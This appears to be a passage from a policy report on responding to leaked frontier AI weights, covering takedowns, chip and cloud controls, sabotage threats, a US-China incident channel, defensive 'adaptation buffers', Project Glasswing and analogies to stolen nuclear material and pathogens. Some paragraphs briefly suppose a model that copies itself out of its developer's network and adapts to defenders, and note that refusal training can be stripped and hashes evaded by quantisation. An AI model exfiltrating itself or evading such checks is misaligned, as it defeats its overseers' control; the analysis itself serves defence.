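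No government tried to contain the leaked file. In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, complaining that the company's vetting had been minimal and that the full model had appeared online within days (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). On 18 July, less than five months after the leak, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for many commercial uses, so there was little left to contain.

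By contrast, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, didn't demand removal when one of the company's models leaked in January 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model on Hugging Face around 28 January, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Within days Mensch confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, and the file was still up when VentureBeat's article appeared.

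Mensch described the model as old, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. The file carried a watermark, which can help a developer work out whose copy leaked but can't stop anyone from running the model.

The Mistral leak also shows how easily hash matching can miss a leaked file. The file first posted was a quantised version, which stores each number less precisely to save space, and another user soon converted it back to a larger format. Hashes of Mistral's own full-precision weights would have matched neither file. A site would need a copy of the real weights to compare the numbers themselves, and developers would hesitate to hand that over.

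Some users were also ready to defeat a takedown. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one person proposed removing the file. Another replied that they were sharing it by torrent, and a third promised to upload it again if it disappeared.

Neither leak was a full test of containment, because neither company treated its model as dangerous and nobody faced prison for keeping a copy. If a government announced that a leaked model could help build biological weapons and that sharing it was a serious crime, large sites would probably act within hours and many hobbyists would delete their files. But the people who comply are the least likely to do harm. A few determined sharers can keep a torrent available, so the number of people with copies could fall by 90% while the danger fell much less.

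### Running the copy

If the leaked weights can't be recalled, the government can try to keep whoever has them from running the model. How well that works depends on how many chips that person or group needs.

Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them. Together they have

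8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

The model fits, leaving 128 gigabytes for the software and the temporary data stored for each conversation. That is enough for a small group of users. Storing each number in half the space would usually make the answers slightly worse but would let the model fit in four chips.

A commercial service needs far more hardware. Suppose ten million people each make ten requests a day, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. The service must produce 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million per second, and roughly twice that at busy times. If a well-run server produces 5,000 tokens per second across all its users, the service needs about 460 servers, or some 3,700 chips. Real speeds vary widely with the model and the length of the conversations, but the service would still need thousands of chips.

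Denying chips can therefore stop a thief from offering the model to a whole country or running huge numbers of copies in parallel, but not from having the model or using it for a few important tasks. Even a single crowded server producing only 1,000 tokens per second would generate about 86 million tokens a day, plenty for a team looking for flaws in one power company's software.

The newest American chip control illustrates this difference in scale. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule on renting advanced chips through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company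 whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. American export rules measure computing power in these units. A data centre's owner may also need permission for chips it already has if it starts using them this way.

The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company could rent more than 90 eight-chip servers and stay under the limit, and each server could hold a stolen terabyte-sized model. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States has also allowed some sales of H200 chips to China under licence.

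The rule is also slow for an emergency. Data centres that already provide this much computing have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can move faster by notifying a particular supplier that its chips are at risk of going to a restricted data centre, but only for the large-scale use that the rule covers. A supplier might also challenge an order in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it that authority.

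**Checks by cloud providers.** A provider can close an account within minutes, faster than a regulator can act, but it has to know which account to close. The November rule pushes data centres to find out who owns their customers, which helps against a Chinese company that rents openly, but less against a criminal using a stolen credit card or a newly formed company in a country that isn't on the list.

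A customer's identity also doesn't reveal which model it is running. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and how much data moves in and out, but thousands of legitimate customers run large open-weight models with the same pattern. To find the stolen model, the provider would have to inspect the customer's files or memory. Customers can encrypt their files, and some newer chps keep data encrypted even while processing it, which is called confidential computing. Rosen and Covino want the government to speed up research on this technique because it would protect developers' weights, but it would also hide a thief's copy from the provider.

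Cloud checks are still worth having, because a criminal who can't rent chips must buy them, which takes time and leaves records. Rosen and Covino propose an exchange where model developers and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt AI agents used for hacking. It could also send a stolen model's fingerprint to every large provider on the first day, but it wouldn't reach providers outside the group or anyone running the model on a server at home.

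### Going after the holder

The best opportunity to stop a theft comes while the file is still moving. Thieves often send stolen data to a rented server and collect it later. If the developer notices a slow transfer before it finishes, it can cut the connection and leave the thief with a partial model, which is much less useful because each answer is calculated using the whole network. If the complete file has reached the rented server but the thief hasn't collected it, police can seize the machine or persuade its owner to disconnect it. Police in a friendly country can do this within hours if they already have a contact and a legal basis, but in a hostile country the request may only warn the thief.

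Once the thief has the file at home, police need a name, an address and a warrant. They could realistically arrest an employee within days if the employee's login appears in the developer's records. Officers can take the drives and question the suspect, and prosecutors can offer a lighter sentence for help in finding other copies. Even after a confession, the government would have to assume that a copy might remain, because the thief could have hidden a drive or stored the file in an online account under a false name.

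A demand for deletion has the same weakness. A company that received the weights by mistake, or a researcher who downloaded them out of curiosity, may delete them and sign a statement saying so. A criminal has an incentive to promise deletion for money and keep a copy. Paying might still delay a public posting, but it would also show other thieves that weights are worth stealing. A foreign government can't agree to delete the weights without admitting that it has them.

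Sanctions freeze a target's assets and forbid others to do business with it. They hurt companies that need foreign customers, banks or chips, so they could discourage a company from selling a service built on the stolen model. But they are slow, because officials must first establish who was responsible. In the SolarWinds case, they came four months after the hack became public. They would have less effect on an intelligence service, which has no foreign customers to lose and would already have had the model for months.

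### When a state has the weights

If a state holds the model, most of these measures affect only how widely that state can use it. The remaining options are to negotiate with the state or threaten it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls for planning before a crisis. She imagines the US government taking direct control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. An office would track rival countries and write plans for several crises, including the theft of weights by a well-resourced state. She wants these plans to be about as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, America's general plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. The office would be separate from the teams building the AI, because those teams might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify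 moving faster.

Her proposal is useful mainly because she insists that someone write the plan before the theft, but she says little about what should be in it. In a footnote, she concedes that nobody can "unrelease" stolen weights and calls for crisis diplomacy with whoever holds them. She doesn't specify what the United States would ask for. It could seek a promise not to share the copy further, a promise the thief might want to keep anyway, or a promise not to use it for particular attacks. The United States could check the second promise only by watching for such attacks.

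*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on threats. It argues that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Hastings-Woodhouse summarises the argument, a rival would begin with measures such as espionage and cyberattacks and, if they failed, escalate up to physical attacks on data centres.

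The argument concerns races to build AI, but supporters of containment can extend it to stolen weights. The United States could warn that American agencies will disrupt any attempt by a thief to use a stolen American model to train a more powerful successor. The threat is plausible because such training needs many thousands of chips and large supplies of power and cooling, in places that satellites and spies can find. Saboteurs could corrupt the software, damage the cooling or interfere with the power. The threat might discourage a state from fully exploiting the stolen weights, even though it would still have them.

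Attribution is a serious problem for this idea. A threat works only if the thief expects the victim to discover the theft and identify the right culprit, and a careful intelligence service expects neither. The victim's evidence may also be too weak to justify an attack, and a third country could plant false evidence to set two rivals against each other. The victim would also have to know that the data centre was using the stolen model. There is no warning that someone has loaded a set of weights comparable to radar, which can detect a missile launch within minutes, so the victim would probably find out only from a spy or an intercepted message.

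The other main objection is that an attack could escalate. A data centre in China is on the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and Chinese leaders might not believe that an attack on it was meant to be limited. They could retaliate against American data centres, which are just as fixed and easy to find. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to prepare for the reverse case, in which a nuclear-armed adversary threatens military action, up to nuclear strikes, because it thinks an American project is about to gain a decisive advantage. Claiming a right to sabotage Chinese projects will make it harder for the United States to object if China does the same.

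Threatening sabotage therefore makes sense only in the extreme case, where a state uses a stolen model to build something much more dangerous at a site that American intelligence has identified. It wouldn't help against a single server in a ministry basement. A government that wants the option also has to prepare it years ahead, because agencies can't arrange secret access to a foreign data centre in the week after a leak.

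### The channel to Beijing

A threat is less likely to start a war if the two sides can talk quickly, and Washington and Beijing have been trying to arrange this for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 summit near San Francisco. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in going further, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

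In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" in nearly identical words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the channel was for SI incidents and the Chinese government said it was for AI incidents, but neither text defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what either side should report or what should happen after an alert.

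Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. None of them mentioned stolen weights. Triolo added that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before it could share that information with the other.

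The channel fits some leaks much better than others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. If Chinese intelligence had stolen the weights, an American warning would reveal that the United States had discovered the theft, and Beijing would deny the theft. If criminals had posted an American model for anyone to download, or if a model had copied itself to servers in China, the two governments would share an interest in stopping it. Chinese authorities could reach machines that no American agency could. Even then, American officials would have to decide how much to reveal about a model that China might want.

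The channel could also help the United States explain a limited action, such as disabling a criminal's server in China, before Chinese officials mistook it for the start of a larger attack. EconoTimes cites a similar concern from Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. The American explanation would be believable only if officials on both sides already knew each other and had practised.

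Chip controls make that relationship harder to build. BIS released its remote-access rule only days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, though Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. The 2024 talks turned into an argument about export controls, and an emergency call about a leaked model could too if Washington tightened those controls in the same week.

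## The view that copies are permanent and defences must be hurried

A thief can keep a hidden copy, so officials can't be sure that an arrest or takedown has ended a leak. They would learn of a missed copy only when someone used it. Supporters of the adaptation view would therefore put most of the effort into reducing the damage a copy can do.

They point out that some dangerous technologies can be controlled because they require a scarce ingredient, and that weights don't require one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes the effort behind nuclear controls, which has included a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Weights can be copied without using anything up, and a small team can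 run them on a single server.

Defences also work when nobody has found the thief or even noticed the theft. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its network is safe from attacks through that flaw, whether the attacker has a stolen model, a free one released six months later or no model at all.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) set out the general idea before anyone applied it to leaks. It separates measures that change what AI systems can do, or who can use them, from measures that change the society around them, and calls the second kind a "crucial complement" to the first. Its framework covers avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For a leaked model good at hacking, this could mean prosecuting people who attack with it, fixing the software they target and keeping backups.

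The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined the UK's readiness for AI emergencies in September 2025. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it warned of a growing risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors. A leaked model could lead to both while the search for the copy continued.

Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues on economic grounds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country which handles damaging AI incidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. He expects such incidents to become a normal part of using the technology. His argument covers many kinds of AI incident, so it supports spending on defences even if no weights ever leak.

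### The adaptation buffer

The idea of an adaptation buffer comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner, an AI policy researcher, was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. She objects that although the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, matching any particular level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

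She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller amounts, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would instead use the months before an ability spreads to prepare for it. She suggests that developers can gain more time by keeping their newest models closed for a while and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. A leak immediately ends the time gained by keeping a model closed, but not the time gained by forecasting, because a government that expected the ability may already have started preparing.

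### Estimating what a leak changes

Officials can use the gap between open-weight and closed models as a first estimate of how much time defenders lose to a leak. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the general gap at about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

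These lags run from the closed model's release, but a thief can take a model before then. Suppose the developer holds a finished model for *h* months before releasing it, open-weight models match it *L* months after release, and the leak happens *d* months after the model is finished. A public leak then brings the ability forward by

*A* = *h* + *L* − *d*

Suppose a model is ready on 1 January and goes on sale on 1 May. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between 1 September and 1 December. A leak on 1 February would give the public the model's abilities seven to ten months early. If the leak came on 1 August, the public would have them only one to four months early, which may not justify drastic measures.

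Using the same dates, suppose power companies need nine months from 1 January to prepare. Without a leak, they would be exposed for a month at most, and perhaps not at all. After the February leak, they would be exposed for eight months unless they worked faster.

The estimate depends heavily on how long the developer withholds the model. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and did not release it publicly. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. On that forecast, a public leak on 7 April would have come eight to fourteen months before many other developers had comparable models. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as far ahead, but some of its rivals would also keep their models closed, which would make the public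 wait longer.

The estimate fails when open developers would never have released a model with the ability in question. A company worried about biological weapons might leave the relevant data out of training, so that its open-weight model never learns to help make them. A leaked closed model could then give the public an ability it would otherwise not have had for years, if ever. Training an open model to refuse such requests changes the estimate much less, because users can remove the refusals.

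The lag also varies by ability, which an average doesn't show. An open-weight model may match a closed one at writing and mathematics but remain well behind at breaking into networks, so officials should compare the two on the ability that worries them. The formula describes a public leak, not a secret theft by one intelligence service. Such a theft gives criminals nothing at first.

### Project Glasswing

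Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest public example of using a buffer to prepare. About 50 organisations took part at first, mostly makers and maintainers of software the internet depends on. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

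The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. This result is encouraging because Mozilla controls its own code and can send repairs straight to users.

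Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 such projects. One flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. The maintainers fixed that one. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for open-source software on 2 November:

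| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers fixed it | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. More than half of those reports (3,225) went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

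In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of findings, 15 of them since September, while the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

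Both figures, 217 and 629, leave out some repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. Open-source maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But even by the higher figure, thousands of reported flaws were still open after seven months.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence about the danger of a leak, because most attackers didn't have the model. The number of duplicate reports is more worrying. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* quotes Linux founder Linus Torvalds complaining in May that different researchers were using the same AI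 tools and reporting the same flaws. Attackers running a stolen copy would probably find many of the same flaws.

A thief who reached the weights through the developer's network may also have taken the developer's list of unrepaired flaws. Investigators should check this at once, because with the list the thief could start attacking without spending weeks searching for flaws.

### Slow repairs

Finding a flaw now takes little human effort, but people still have to confirm it, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The team behind OpenSSL, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its monthly security messages had risen from about nine to about 70. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software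 is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

Even if maintainers made all 629 repairs in the seven months after Glasswing began, they fixed only about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reported flaws would take roughly four years to fix. If a leak shortened the buffer by seven months, most of this work would still be unfinished.

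Maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws first, though, and money and better tools can speed up the work. Companies using Claude Security, another Anthropic product, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. After a leak, a government could pay engineers to help small projects and ask the developer to use its best model to write repairs. The United States could possibly do this through Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July 2026 to create a clearinghouse for software flaws.

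A software update protects only the people who install it, and many victims of the NSA hacking tools leaked in 2017 had not done so. Hospitals and power companies often have to test an update before installing it on essential equipment. In the meantime, they can require a second proof of identity at login, disconnect machines that don't need the internet, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These precautions take days or weeks and also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

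Few organisations pay for such work in advance. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that this is because one company or agency bears the cost of making a shared system more robust, while everyone who uses it benefits. He proposes that developers and governments tell each other beforehand what they would do after particular warning signs. A software company that knew the government would send engineers after a leak could plan how to use them.

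### DNA orders and disease surveillance

The human body can't be repaired quickly, so defences against biological weapons concentrate on the materials an attacker needs and on noticing an outbreak early. An attacker could get instructions for making a virus from a leaked model, but would still need the DNA. Most people who want a long piece of DNA order it from a company. A company that screens its orders compares each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, checks who the customer is and why they want it.

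Attackers can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, split an order between several companies or use a laboratory machine to make the DNA themselves. AI can also help them disguise an order. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got through common screening software undetected. After the team worked with suppliers on an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening companies would need similar help after a leak, and the developer could provide it by testing what its model can disguise.

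If screening fails, health surveillance can still detect an outbreak. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage, which may contain a virus before many people see a doctor. Some laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample, so they can notice an organism that nobody thought to look for. Early warning matters because outbreaks grow quickly. If infections double every four days, officials who notice an outbreak 12 days sooner face one-eighth as many cases.

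Screening companies could tighten their checks within days of a leak, and health agencies could alert their laboratories just as fast. Toner's other suggestions, such as universal flu vaccines, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and stockpiles of protective equipment, take months or years. She offers them as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. She argues that the buffer for this danger has already begun, and cites OpenAI's finding that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats.

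### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government applied much the same reasoning to encryption. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies expect such AI abilities to reach criminals and hostile states, and want to strengthen the country's systems before that happens.

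The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency wants operators to remove several unapproved methods, some of them common on ordinary websites. Where a system can't change yet, a larger version of an established method may serve as a stopgap. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

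An order President Trump signed in June 2026 requires the most important systems to adopt the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. These deadlines would look very late if a model able to break current encryption leaked in 2027.

There is no public evidence that such a model exists. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised companies to upgrade quickly. Outsiders can't judge the danger because the government hasn't named the affected methods. The people who know the details have apparently promised to keep them secret, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

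Operators may eventually have to replace the new methods too. On 30 November Anthropic published research in which an unreleased model made progress on the mathematics behind lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. The company saw no practical effect on today's systems, but the results lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice those standards use. The NSA's guidance still recommends the standards, but operators would be wise to build systems that let them change methods without buying new hardware.

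Better encryption can't protect messages that spies have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data now in order to read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this problem. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, some secrets will be exposed when

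*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, a hospital needs four years to change its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the current encryption in 15 years. The records are safe, because the last ones encrypted the old way need to stay secret only until year 14. If a leaked model lets attackers break the encryption in eight years instead, even changing it tomorrow wouldn't protect records that someone has already copied, which would become readable two years too soon.

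### The danger of giving up too early

Supporters of containment reply that officials who assume a copy is permanent may miss the one chance to stop it. That chance may last only a few hours, while the file is still on a rented server that police could seize.

Whether the government should try to prevent a public leak depends on how much the attempt would slow the defenders. Suppose a public leak would make an ability available seven months sooner, and quick police action has a one in five chance of preventing it. On average, the attempt gains 1.4 months. The police officers involved wouldn't otherwise be repairing software, so defenders lose almost no time and the government should try. But if officials had to keep software makers uninformed for two months for the sake of the operation, defenders would probably lose more time than they gained. The calculation is crude, because a month's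 delay can matter much more for one kind of defence than for another.

Toner's position is closer to this view than the title of her essay suggests. She objects to controls meant to last indefinitely, but supports limited efforts to delay the spread of an ability. She also accepts that her strategy may fail if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. Containment matters more where defences are slow and a single attack could kill many people, so officials should try harder to stop the spread of a model good at biology than one good at finding software flaws.

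Toner also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. A model that copied itself out of its developer's network might be able to study the defenders' repairs and change its methods. Officials would then have a stronger reason to keep looking for the copy and the computers running it, even while they hurried the defences.

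## What plans for other stolen technologies show about recovery

The choice between trying to recover a leaked model and speeding up defences depends largely on whether anyone can undo the leak. Governments have faced the same question about the theft of other dangerous things, and have written detailed plans for some of them.

A loss is *recoverable* if the owner can get back what was stolen and be confident that the thief has nothing left, as with a nuclear weapon. A thief can grow more of a dangerous pathogen, so getting the vials back does not show that none is left. A loss is *revocable* if the thief can keep what was stolen but other people can stop it from working, as with a cryptographic key. It is *permanent* if neither is possible and the owner can only limit what the thief gains, as with the hacking tools that the NSA and the CIA lost and the chip-making secrets that engineers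 took from the Taiwanese company TSMC.

### Nuclear material and weapons

Uranium and plutonium can't be in two places at once, so a theft leaves a gap that someone can measure. A plant compares the stock it should have with the stock it finds:

inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A nuclear plant's measured inventory rarely matches its records exactly, because instruments aren't perfect and some material sticks to pipes. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.1% could be off by 8 kilograms without any theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb. In 1965 a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for about 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium, and experts still disagree about whether someone stole it.

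American reporting rules allow for this uncertainty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft* requires a company licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium or certain kinds of uranium to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of discovering a loss, theft or attempted theft. The deadline doesn't apply to inventory differences, which would otherwise cause constant false alarms.

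A second rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of physical security events*, sets deadlines by urgency. A nuclear site has 15 minutes to call once it starts responding to an attack, or once officials warn it to expect an attack within 12 hours. It has an hour if it has reason to believe that someone has stolen material, tried to steal it or threatened to. It has four hours to report an intruder in a protected area, and eight to report an uncorrected weakness that could let someone in unnoticed. Before the NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) set these separate deadlines, sites had one hour to report any physical security event.

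In the 15-minute call, the site has to give only its name, the kind of attack and whether the attack is imminent, under way or over. It can call the local police first, and it can retract a report that proves wrong, but it must call back with significant new facts. A manager therefore loses little by reporting early.

The US military uses the code name "Empty Quiver" to report the seizure, theft or loss of an American nuclear weapon, as defined in a 2018 Department of the Air Force manual. It belongs to a class of urgent reports called PINNACLE. The manual's replacement, *Operational Reporting* (2026), sets a goal of getting a PINNACLE report to the national command centre within 15 minutes of the incident, and forbids commanders to delay it while they gather more facts. *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, an unofficial copy of an older report format, lists the thief's likely escape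 route, the make-up of the recovery force and its radio links among the details to send, which suggests the format was designed for a pursuit.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010) settles in advance who is in charge. The military leads the response if it had custody of the weapon, and it supports the Energy Department if that department had custody. Officials must treat every incident as hostile until someone proves otherwise. Troops from the nearest base secure the site, and a task force under a general or admiral then takes over. The Navy and the Air Force train these task forces and certify whether their staff are ready, and the document calls for at least one full-scale exercise a year.

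The Energy Department also keeps search teams, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which have used portable and airborne detectors to look for radioactive material since the 1970s. Military staff can sometimes disable a weapon before they lose it, and the 2018 manual has a separate code name for that.

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of an American nuclear weapon, so the record consists of accidents and mistakes. In 1966 two military aircraft collided over Spain and four bombs fell. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* describes a three-month search that ended with the recovery of one bomb from the Mediterranean. Nobody was trying to hide it from the searchers. In 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours that they were missing. A 15-minute deadline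 achieves little if discovery takes that long. Still, there were only six warheads to find, because warheads can't be copied.

### Dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and plague that could do severe harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss of a select agent to immediately tell law enforcement and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS). The laboratory must report even if the agent is later recovered. Older federal guidance, APHIS/CDC's *Information Document for Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents*, defines a theft as unauthorised removal and a loss as a failure to account for the agent.

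The laboratory then files a written form within seven days. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS CDC Form 3 Guidance Document*, the laboratory states on the form whether it told the FBI, whether it recovered the agent and how long the agent was missing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident response* also requires each registered laboratory to have its own written plan for theft, loss or release and to rehearse it at least once a year.

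These rules produce plenty of reports, but almost none about theft. The Federal Select Agent Program's report to Congress for 2019, as quoted by the advocacy group Judicial Watch, listed 219 releases, 13 losses and no thefts. For 2024, the programme described a small number of incidents, none of which posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. These figures are less reassuring about theft than about accidents, because a scientist can take a drop from a vial, put the vial back and grow as much as they want elsewhere.

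The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, grew the spores used in the 2001 anthrax attacks from a flask in his care. The attacks killed five people. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. No laboratory had reported a theft that would have warned anyone before the attacks. Officials couldn't recall the spores already in the mail, so they offered antibiotics to about 10,000 people and decontaminated buildings.

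In 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials were missing, and dozens of federal agents soon arrived. Butler then signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later disowned the statement. Nobody ever found the vials, so even after a fast report and a large search, officials had to rely on Butler's word about what had happened to them.

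Authorities can therefore recover a stolen pathogen only before someone grows more of it. Pathogens resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, but growing a dangerous culture takes skill, equipment and days of work, while anyone can copy a file.

### False certificates from DigiNotar

A website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate, a digital statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. The browser accepts the certificate if a company on its trusted list has signed it. In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of one such company, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, to sign at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Anyone who held that certificate and controlled a network could pose as Gmail and read users' messages.

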